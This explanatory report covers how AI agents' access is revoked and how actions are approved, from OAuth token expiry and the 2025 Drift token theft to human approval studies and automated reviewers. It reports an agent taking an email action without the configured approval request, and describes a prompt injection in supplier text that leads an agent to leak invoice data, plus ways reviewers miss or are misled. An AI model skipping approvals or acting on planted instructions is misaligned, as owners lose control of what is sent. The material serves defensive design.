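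Suppose the authorization server issues a 60-minute token of this kind at 10:00, and the owner revokes the agent's access at 10:10. The mail service will accept the token until 11:00, 50 minutes after the revocation. An agent that makes one call every five seconds could make 600 calls in that time.

The service can close most of this gap by sending the token to the authorization server to check whether it is still active, a method defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The reply can include the scopes and expiry time if the token is valid, but should contain only `"active": false` if it has been revoked.

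A lookup for every call would add ten requests to the Friday task, and far more for a busy service with many users. Richer therefore lets services store the reply for a while, although this brings back part of the gap, because the owner may revoke the token just after the service has stored a positive answer. Let *L* be the token's lifetime, *r* its age when the owner revokes it, *c* the time for which the service stores a reply, and *d* the delay before the authorization server's own machines all know about the revocation. The token can then work for at most

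*W* = min(*L* − *r*, *c* + *d*)

after the revocation. The first term applies because a stored reply may not outlive the token.

| How the mail service checks a 60-minute token | Longest use after revocation at minute 10 |
|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 50 minutes |
| Lookup, with replies stored for 5 minutes | 5 minutes plus *d* |
| Lookup for every call | *d* |

A provider can avoid lookups by issuing shorter-lived tokens. With five-minute tokens, access ends no more than five minutes after the permission is withdrawn, but the assistant has to renew its token more often during long tasks.

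Shared security signals, which are messages warning another company that an account or device is no longer safe, shorten the delay before anybody revokes a token. An employer's security team may learn of a stolen laptop hours before the employee thinks of the connectors on it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard from February, would let a security tool or an outside sign-in provider ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to sign in again. This would stop renewal everywhere that the server controls. A mail service that checks only signatures and expiry times would still accept existing access tokens unless it also received the signal.

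### Different controls stop different things

A change to one control may leave the others untouched.

| What the user or developer does | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a ChatGPT app from "Always allow" to "Always ask" | Actions without an approval request | The provider grant |
| Disconnects the account in ChatGPT | ChatGPT's future access through that account | Use of data that ChatGPT already holds |
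| Revokes access at the mail provider | Renewal of the token | Access tokens that the service checks only for expiry |
| Tightens a tool policy on Anthropic's platform | Unapproved calls in new sessions | Unapproved calls in running sessions |

OpenAI tells users to disconnect an account if they want to end access through it, and adds that the provider may have separate controls for unlinking accounts. Its whitepaper lists events after which OpenAI typically revokes and deletes stored credentials immediately, including when a user is deleted and when a user or administrator turns off an app. Changing an approval level is not on the list, so if a user selects "Always ask" because an app seems suspicious, the stored token would still work for anyone who had stolen it.

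On Anthropic's agent platform, sessions keep the tool configuration they started with. Suppose a developer notices at 10:00 that the invoice agent is sending strange messages and changes the send tool from `always_allow` to `always_ask`. New sessions will wait for approval before sending, but one that began at 9:00 will keep sending without it. The developer must also stop that session or cut off its access to the mail account. Fixed configurations make long sessions predictable but work poorly in emergencies.

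In an emergency, it makes sense to stop the agent first and revoke the provider grant immediately afterwards. Stopping the agent doesn't depend on how quickly the mail service starts rejecting a revoked token. Revocation is still necessary because it also disables copies of the token outside the assistant.

### What remains after access has ended

Revocation prevents future calls but has less effect on work already under way. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect depends on how far the operation has progressed. If the agent has prepared the message to the accountant but not sent it, a new permission check can stop it. Once the mail service has accepted the message, perhaps to deliver at 17:00, revoking the agent's token doesn't cancel the delivery, and the owner needs a cancel function in the mail service. After delivery, no permission system can retrieve the information.

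Sometimes nobody knows which of these stages an action has reached. For example, an agent may order printer paper and never receive the shop's reply. If the owner then revokes the agent's access, the agent can't try again, but the first order may already have gone through, so the owner has to ask the shop. If the agent keeps its access, it may order the paper twice. Shops can recognise a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for instance by splitting the order or using another tool, so the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier.

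A main agent may give part of its task to sub-agents, each with its own credentials, and these can also keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. Requests for approval may also remain open after a halt. Anthropic warns that interrupting a session might leave a call from one of its parallel threads waiting for an answer, and advises developers to allow or deny it themselves. Otherwise, someone could later approve an action from an abandoned task.

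Copied data is what most often remains after a permission is withdrawn. OpenAI treats what an app retrieves as part of the conversation, so the invoice amounts stay in the chat for as long as the workspace's retention rules allow. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of sessions on its agent platform until the developer deletes them. ChatGPT's sync apps build a searchable, encrypted copy of the files an organisation chooses. They update the copy every hour and remove material when a user loses access to the original. An employee who loses access to a folder just after an update might still find its contents through ChatGPT for most of an hour. Administrators can also delete the copied data when they revoke the credentials used to sync it.

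### Withdrawing one delegation among several agents

Suppose the business owner uses a bookkeeping agent and a tax agent. Both delegate reading to the same document agent, which passes foreign invoices to a translation agent at another company:

```text
owner -> bookkeeping agent -> document agent -> translation agent
owner -> tax agent         -> document agent
```

The owner now ends the bookkeeping agent's right to use the document agent. The tax agent still needs the document agent and has independent authority to use it. Ordinary OAuth revocation doesn't settle whether the document agent should stop, because it cancels a token rather than one relationship among agents.

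Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule. An agent loses its authority only if every valid chain of delegation between it and the owner passed through the withdrawn link. If *G* is the whole network, *e* the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a valid chain connects to the owner, then the agents that must stop are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

The backslash means "except those in". In the example, all four agents remain reachable through the tax agent or directly from the owner, so *T* is empty and the document agent continues the tax agent's work. Without the tax agent, both the document agent and the translation agent would have to stop.

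Two simpler methods fail here. The first stops the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and every agent below it, which would needlessly disable the document agent and the translation agent. The second searches only within the company where the withdrawal happened. If there were no tax agent, this method would stop the document agent but miss the translation agent, which would keep authority that nobody meant it to have.

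When several links are withdrawn at once, the system needs to calculate their combined effect. Removing either the bookkeeping agent's link to the document agent or the tax agent's link stops no agents, but removing both stops the document agent and the translation agent. A system that calculated each withdrawal separately and combined the results would leave both running. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated networks, Liu and colleagues found that this method left running at least one agent that should have stopped in about 21% of cases. The problem is most likely to matter during an incident, when an administrator withdraws many links together.

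A further test of VERA's rule used 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with 20 runs of each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals, stopping everything below the withdrawn link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and searching within one company did so in 49.0%. VERA's rule was right every time because the tests used it to define the right answer. The failures of the simpler methods are more informative, but the workflows were controlled examples and may not show how often these failures occur in practice.

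VERA lets each company check for itself whether a revocation has cut off an agent. The company behind the delegating agent signs each link, and the company behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the links it has accepted. This prevents anyone from making an agent appear cut off by leaving out a link that still supports it. For a network of 2,000 agents, the check took just under half a second. It runs when news of a revocation arrives, so it doesn't slow down each tool call.

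The rule assumes that any one valid chain is enough. A business that required two agents to approve the same payment would need a different rule. VERA's single-link withdrawal would also be unsuitable for an owner who distrusts the document agent itself and wants to withdraw all its authority.

Liu and colleagues do not address how quickly notice of a withdrawal arrives, which they leave to a separate delivery system. They suggest allowing for a number of actions equal to the actions per minute multiplied by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delivery delay. At 12 calls a minute, with a 60-minute lifetime and a 5-minute delay, 12 × 65 = 780 calls could get through after the withdrawal.

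### The theft of Drift's OAuth tokens in August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025 attackers used Drift's OAuth tokens to copy data from those accounts. They had stolen the tokens from Drift's own systems and didn't need to trick the chatbot through prompt injection.

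Mandiant, the security company that investigated the breach for Salesloft, traced it back to March. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers first entered Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub. They later reached Drift's cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens for customers' connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The tokens gave them access to customer accounts, support cases, user records and sales opportunities. They exported large volumes of this data and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. On 9 August they also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in what Google called a very small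 number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number" of customers.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Revoking both kinds was important because anyone holding a working refresh token might have used it to get new access tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the notice did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, so customers who read it had little reason to look for missing data.

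The Drift Email tokens took longer to revoke. On 28 August, 19 days after the tokens were misused, Google's investigation confirmed that they had been compromised. Google then revoked them and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token that Drift stored as potentially compromised. Salesloft later replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It could not invalidate API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, so customers who had used them to connect Drift to other services had to revoke each key in the service that had issued it.

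Revoking the Drift tokens closed the attackers' route into Salesforce, but Larsen warned that they might already have taken sensitive data. Any passwords and keys in that data would still have worked after the tokens were revoked, so customers had to search their records for them and replace each one.

Salesforce went beyond revocation by disabling Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and, later that day, the connections of every other Salesloft product. Mandiant found no sign that the attackers had done more than limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application, so many customers lost a connection that the attackers had not used. Salesforce restored those connections on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. In June 2026, according to its *Security Advisory*, Salesforce also disabled the connection to Klue Battlecards, another outside app, after unusual activity that might have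 exposed some customers' data.

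## Asking before each action and how well people judge the requests

Asking the owner to confirm each action gives them a chance to stop a message before it is sent, since withdrawing permission later can't unsend it. This works only if the request contains the right facts, the owner reads it and understands what the action will do, and the software carries out the action it displayed. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people approve many requests they should refuse, and that they may do worst when such requests are rare.

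### What a request has to show

Before Friday's message goes out, the owner needs to know which tool the agent wants to call, which account it will use, who will receive the message and what the message contains. A request with all of this might look as follows:

```text
Tool:     send_message (mail connector)
Account:  owner@example.com
To:       accountant@example.com
Subject:  Invoices, week 49
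Body:     Four invoices this week ... [full text]

[Deny]   [Allow once]
```

Before approving an email, an owner who has connected both a private and a business mailbox needs to know which account the agent will use. The owner also needs the recipient's full address, because anybody can use the display name "Accountant". The request should include the text and a list of any attachments, since even a message to the right person can contain the wrong data.

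The March 2025 specification of Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that assistants ask users to confirm sensitive operations. It also recommends showing users the inputs of a tool call before sending it, to prevent data leaks, whether accidental or caused by an attack. These are only recommendations, so a product can show less. OpenAI says ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action.

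Showing users the exact inputs to an action doesn't help much if they can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it means approving any code inside the script. A connector request could be just as hard to judge if it identified a document only by an internal number.

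The danger may also lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows they wanted to withhold.

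In a test of what would help, 80 unpaid volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval request. Each person judged 12 requests about email, documents or purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
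| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but with 20 people in each group the estimate is imprecise (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest versions.

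Better requests also take longer to read. The owner gets 260 requests a year to save and send. Reading them would take about 71 minutes a year at 16.3 seconds each, or 2 hours and 24 minutes at the 33.2 seconds each that the better requests take. That seems bearable for one weekly task, but somebody who faced 100 of the better requests a day would spend about 55 minutes a day on them.

### When the action differs from the request

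An informed approval gives little protection if the agent can change the inputs afterwards. Hossain and colleagues propose that the software tie each approval to the tool, file and recipient that it displayed, and check again if any of them changes. The displayed facts should come from the software's own record of the call, because an agent under an attacker's influence might describe a message as the weekly summary while its tool call contained something else. An attacker may also be able to forge the approval click, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that a person agreed.

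Sometimes the approval request never appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. With Claude's connector tools set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but they observed the missing request directly. Creating a draft without approval does less harm than sending a message without it.

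Michael and Roesner found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat needed approval for the same access. They also found no way to approve actions in advance in ordinary chat. OpenAI's current settings allow this, so some of their other observations may also be out of date.

### Phones and approval fatigue

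Early Android phones listed every permission an app requested on one screen at installation. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. Phones have since largely moved to asking when an app requests a particular resource, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that this suits an app that needs a handful of resources. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single task, and asking about each one would wear people out.

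People tend to pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, which is usually called approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

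The true figures are probably worse, because people may not notice their inattention or may not want to admit it. Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who has clicked "Allow" fifty times may simply be tired, and an assistant that turned those clicks into a standing permission would keep acting on approvals the user may have given without much thought.

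### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve them. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review, in which a model checks each tool call instead, the default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with automatic review in an experiment.

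Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

Of the 1,053 testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Automatic review blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports that automatic review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that automatic review allowed. It follows that both stopped the command in 143 − 6 = 137 cases, and neither did in 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

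| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **The person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, or 89.6%, barely more than automatic review stopped alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through, compared with about 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. This suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to recognise. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might look more closely, but the experiment didn't test that.

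Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The share that automatic review blocked stayed about the same throughout. The drop in testers' refusals fits approval fatigue well. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

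Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to support a change to its own product, which is a reason for caution, although small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Shell commands also differ from connector actions. A business owner might spot an unfamiliar email address more easily than a developer spots a harmful command, but Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor shows that a connector request can look entirely ordinary.

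The published results cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also needs to show how many harmless commands each side stopped.

Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. It had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. These users were working on their own projects, but they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

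Willison (2026), a developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. On 22 October Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the comparison now matters to people who never write code.

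### How people approve in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in the experiment, 86.4% of testers approved a command they should have refused, which makes the approval rate look more worrying.

Many users also write rules that prevent the requests from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand to allow certain shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow programs such as Python to run with any input. The second kind of rule has much the same effect as the first, because Python can do almost anything that the shell can. Nearly half of active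 users have in effect approved arbitrary commands in advance if both figures are shares of all active users, or about a quarter if they are shares of those who wrote a rule.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links automatic approval to actual damage. It contributed to 80 of the paper's 290 incident reports, often where users would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. Frequent requests for confirmation can therefore lead people to grant very broad standing permissions, which is the opposite of what the requests are for.

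### When people expect something to be wrong

People did much better in a browser game than in Anthropic's experiment. Players approve or refuse an imaginary coding agent's commands in a 60-second session (scalex.dev, *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*). scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, based on more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions.

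| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players recognised destructive commands far more reliably than commands that stole data. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, which in the game sent data to an outside server. The agent's log displayed the script just above the request, but most players either didn't read it or didn't see what it meant.

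Players also refused many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of generated files, and 59% refused a change that pointed it to an internal software source. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

scalex.dev notes that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would normally meet. The players also knew that they were looking for threats. A study of everyday assistant tasks used a similarly high share. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action.

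| Study | Requests that people should have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | about 60% |
| scalex.dev | about 34% | about 66% |

The studies in the table differ in too many ways to establish why their results vary. Still, people performed far worse in the one study where bad requests were rare and came without warning, which is also the study most like normal work. An owner who has approved 200 genuine invoice requests has little reason to expect the next one to be false.

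Approval in Yan's study also depended on the action. Of the 34 people who saw every request, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. None of them had asked for any of these actions. Many of them probably welcomed the call to the airport, so not every approval was a mistake. The 12 approvals for reading private messages are harder to defend.

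People are similarly willing to go along with an agent's requests for data. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data an assistant could share with other services, and included some data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. An agent that says the task requires certain data is therefore likely to get it.

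### Asking fewer, larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users seem to give plans more attention, perhaps because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and arrives while they are still thinking about the goal.

The figure is hard to interpret because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach or wanting to add a step. Anthropic hasn't reported how often people notice a harmful step hidden in a plan. Still, the comparison shows that users are willing to refuse an agent when it asks about something they have an opinion on.

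Cutting the number of requests may not help. In Yan's study, participants in a second group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and saw about 11 requests each instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every request. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second group saw only requests covered by their own "ask" rules. Both groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects users.

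The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a long task with checks at chosen points along the way. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut task completion time by 13.5% because people caught errors before the agent built further work on them. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job by hand. The study dealt with ordinary errors rather than attacks, but the effects of a harmful step can also spread through the rest of a task.

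For the Friday task, the best time to ask the owner a single question is after the agent has collected the invoices and before it saves or sends anything. A plan the owner approved on Friday morning couldn't include the amounts, and the agent would still have to read text from strangers afterwards. A request made after the invoices are collected could list the four files, the folder, the accountant's address and the full message. The owner would answer one such request a week and could check it against the invoices. The software would have to limit the agent to those exact files and that message, and ask again if a fifth invoice arrived or the address changed.

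## Letting a model decide which actions need a person

Automatic review is a middle option between "Always allow", which lets every call to a tool run, and per-action confirmation, which sends every call to a person who may have stopped reading the requests. A second model checks each tool call and refers only some of them to a person. Suppose the invoice agent calls the send tool twice, first with the accountant's address and then with an address taken from the text of a supplier's invoice. "Always allow" would let both messages go and "Needs approval" would hold both, but an automatic reviewer can let the first one run and block the second.

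The `auto` policy on Anthropic's developer platform, which also covers connector tools, has three outcomes:

| Result of the check | What happens | Can a person change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The call runs | No, it runs at once |
| High-risk | The platform denies the call, the agent receives an error and the session continues | No |
| Undecided | The session pauses for approval | Yes |

A denial is less final in the coding agent Claude Code, which lists recently blocked actions and lets the user retry one with a manual approval.

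### How a call passes through auto mode

Anthropic calls its automatic review auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a safer choice for developers who had been skipping permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists four steps for each action, and the first that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or organisation has written. They may allow the action, block it or require a person's approval.
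2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder run, with exceptions for a few protected locations.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and most connector calls that change data.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.

Claude Code therefore still checks standing permissions first, but it suspends the broadest ones while auto mode is on and restores them afterwards. A rule that allows any shell command, or allows Python to run with any input, would otherwise let the most dangerous commands run without review. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete.

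The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If the 0.4% rate carried over to the Friday task, the review would mistakenly block about two of the owner's 520 actions a year.

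### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file searches. Claude Code withholds the agent's comments and everything the tools return.

Anthropic withholds the agent's comments because they could falsely claim that the user had already approved an action, which might lead the reviewer to allow it. It withholds tool results because an attacker's text arrives through them. In the invoice example, the reviewer would receive the owner's request to send a summary to the accountant, followed by a call that sends invoice data to a stranger. It wouldn't receive the line in the invoice that prompted the call, but it wouldn't need it, because the owner never asked for a message to that address.

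Without the results, the reviewer may also be unable to tell where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Similarly, if an owner writes "my accountant" and leaves the agent to find the address in a contact list, the reviewer sees an address but has no evidence of whose it is. The owner can avoid this by putting the address in the request.

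In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's comments and the tool results to what the reviewer saw made it worse at catching actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds what looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the reviewer checks the assignment first, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's inside the sub-agent. A task the user never requested would then look fully authorised.

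The reviewer can also apply limits that an OAuth scope can't express. If the owner writes "don't send anything until I've checked the amounts", the reviewer should block the message even though the send tool is available. The limit stays in force until the owner lifts it, even if Claude thinks the amounts are correct. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The reviewer rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

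On Anthropic's platform, every user message can serve as evidence of what the user wants. A shop that passes its customers' messages to an agent as user messages therefore lets those customers get tool calls approved. Anthropic advises developers who do this to require a person's approval for any tool they wouldn't let a customer run unchecked.

### When the reviewer keeps blocking

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so the session limit is needed to catch blocked attempts spread through a long session. Users can't change either limit.

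At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take 5,000 calls on average, and three in a row would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent. Repeated blocks therefore tend to have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the reviewer usually lacks information about the user's systems, such as which storage sites belong to the company. The other possibility is that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, in which case a person should take a look.

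There may be nobody to ask during an unattended run. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached either limit, but it now skips the blocked action and lets Claude continue with the rest of the task.

### OpenAI's low-risk setting and Auto-review

ChatGPT's closest equivalent for connectors is "Allow low-risk actions". With this setting, ChatGPT runs actions it rates as low-risk and may ask about or deny the others. A user can also choose the setting from an approval request, and it then covers future low-risk actions through the same connected account. OpenAI lists sending an email and creating a file among the actions that may need more review, so the owner of the Friday task could still face up to 260 requests a year, as with "Allow read actions". OpenAI's guide to these settings gives no error rates.

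Auto-review, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is more like auto mode. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it needs to exceed those limits, or to call a connector tool that requires approval, a second Codex agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

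*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

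| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own messages | Withheld | Included if the user could see them |
| Tool results | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user | Stops the turn |

Codex's reviewer could check that the accountant's address came from the owner's contact list, which Claude's reviewer can't do. But Codex's reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written. No published test compares the two designs with the same underlying model, so it's hard to say which drawback is worse.

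Codex users can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which takes the override into account but may deny the action again.

### From coding to connectors

In October 2026, Anthropic extended automatic review from code to most Claude apps and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. That month, auto mode also became the default in Claude Science, wherever it is available, so the product can run code and call connectors without asking at each step (Anthropic 2026, release notes). In a shared Slack channel, a user also starts auto mode by answering "Allow" when Claude first asks to use a personal connector. Claude then checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive.

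In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the change doesn't affect scheduled tasks or people who have already picked a mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* adds that most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval.

The new default changes what "Needs approval" means for a connector tool. In manual mode, Claude asks the user to approve each call. In auto mode, the result depends on who required the approval. An automated check replaces the Gmail connector's usual request for approval before sending, so an ordinary summary to an accountant would probably go out without Claude asking the user.

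If an organisation has set a connector tool to ask, Claude Code sends the request straight to the user, and the reviewer cannot approve it. Anthropic limits this to sessions where the organisation's setting reaches Claude Code, so an administrator should test the setting from a member's account.

Cowork also has an organisation-wide setting that controls whether members can choose "Always allow" for connector tools that change data. It is off by default. While it is off, members have to approve these tools for each task, even if they chose "Always allow" earlier. Cowork exempts a tool only if its maker has labelled it read-only. Most custom connectors don't have these labels, so Cowork treats even their search tools as able to change data.

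People without an organisation's controls can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* suggests considering this, or at least watching closely, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. This advice applies to the Friday summary, which is sent in the user's name.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines two error rates for automatic reviewers:

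miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions

false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

A model that reviews an agent's actions can reduce false blocks by missing more actions it should stop, and vice versa. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks but raised the miss rate to 17%. The set contained only 52 actions, so 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

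In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the change's history.

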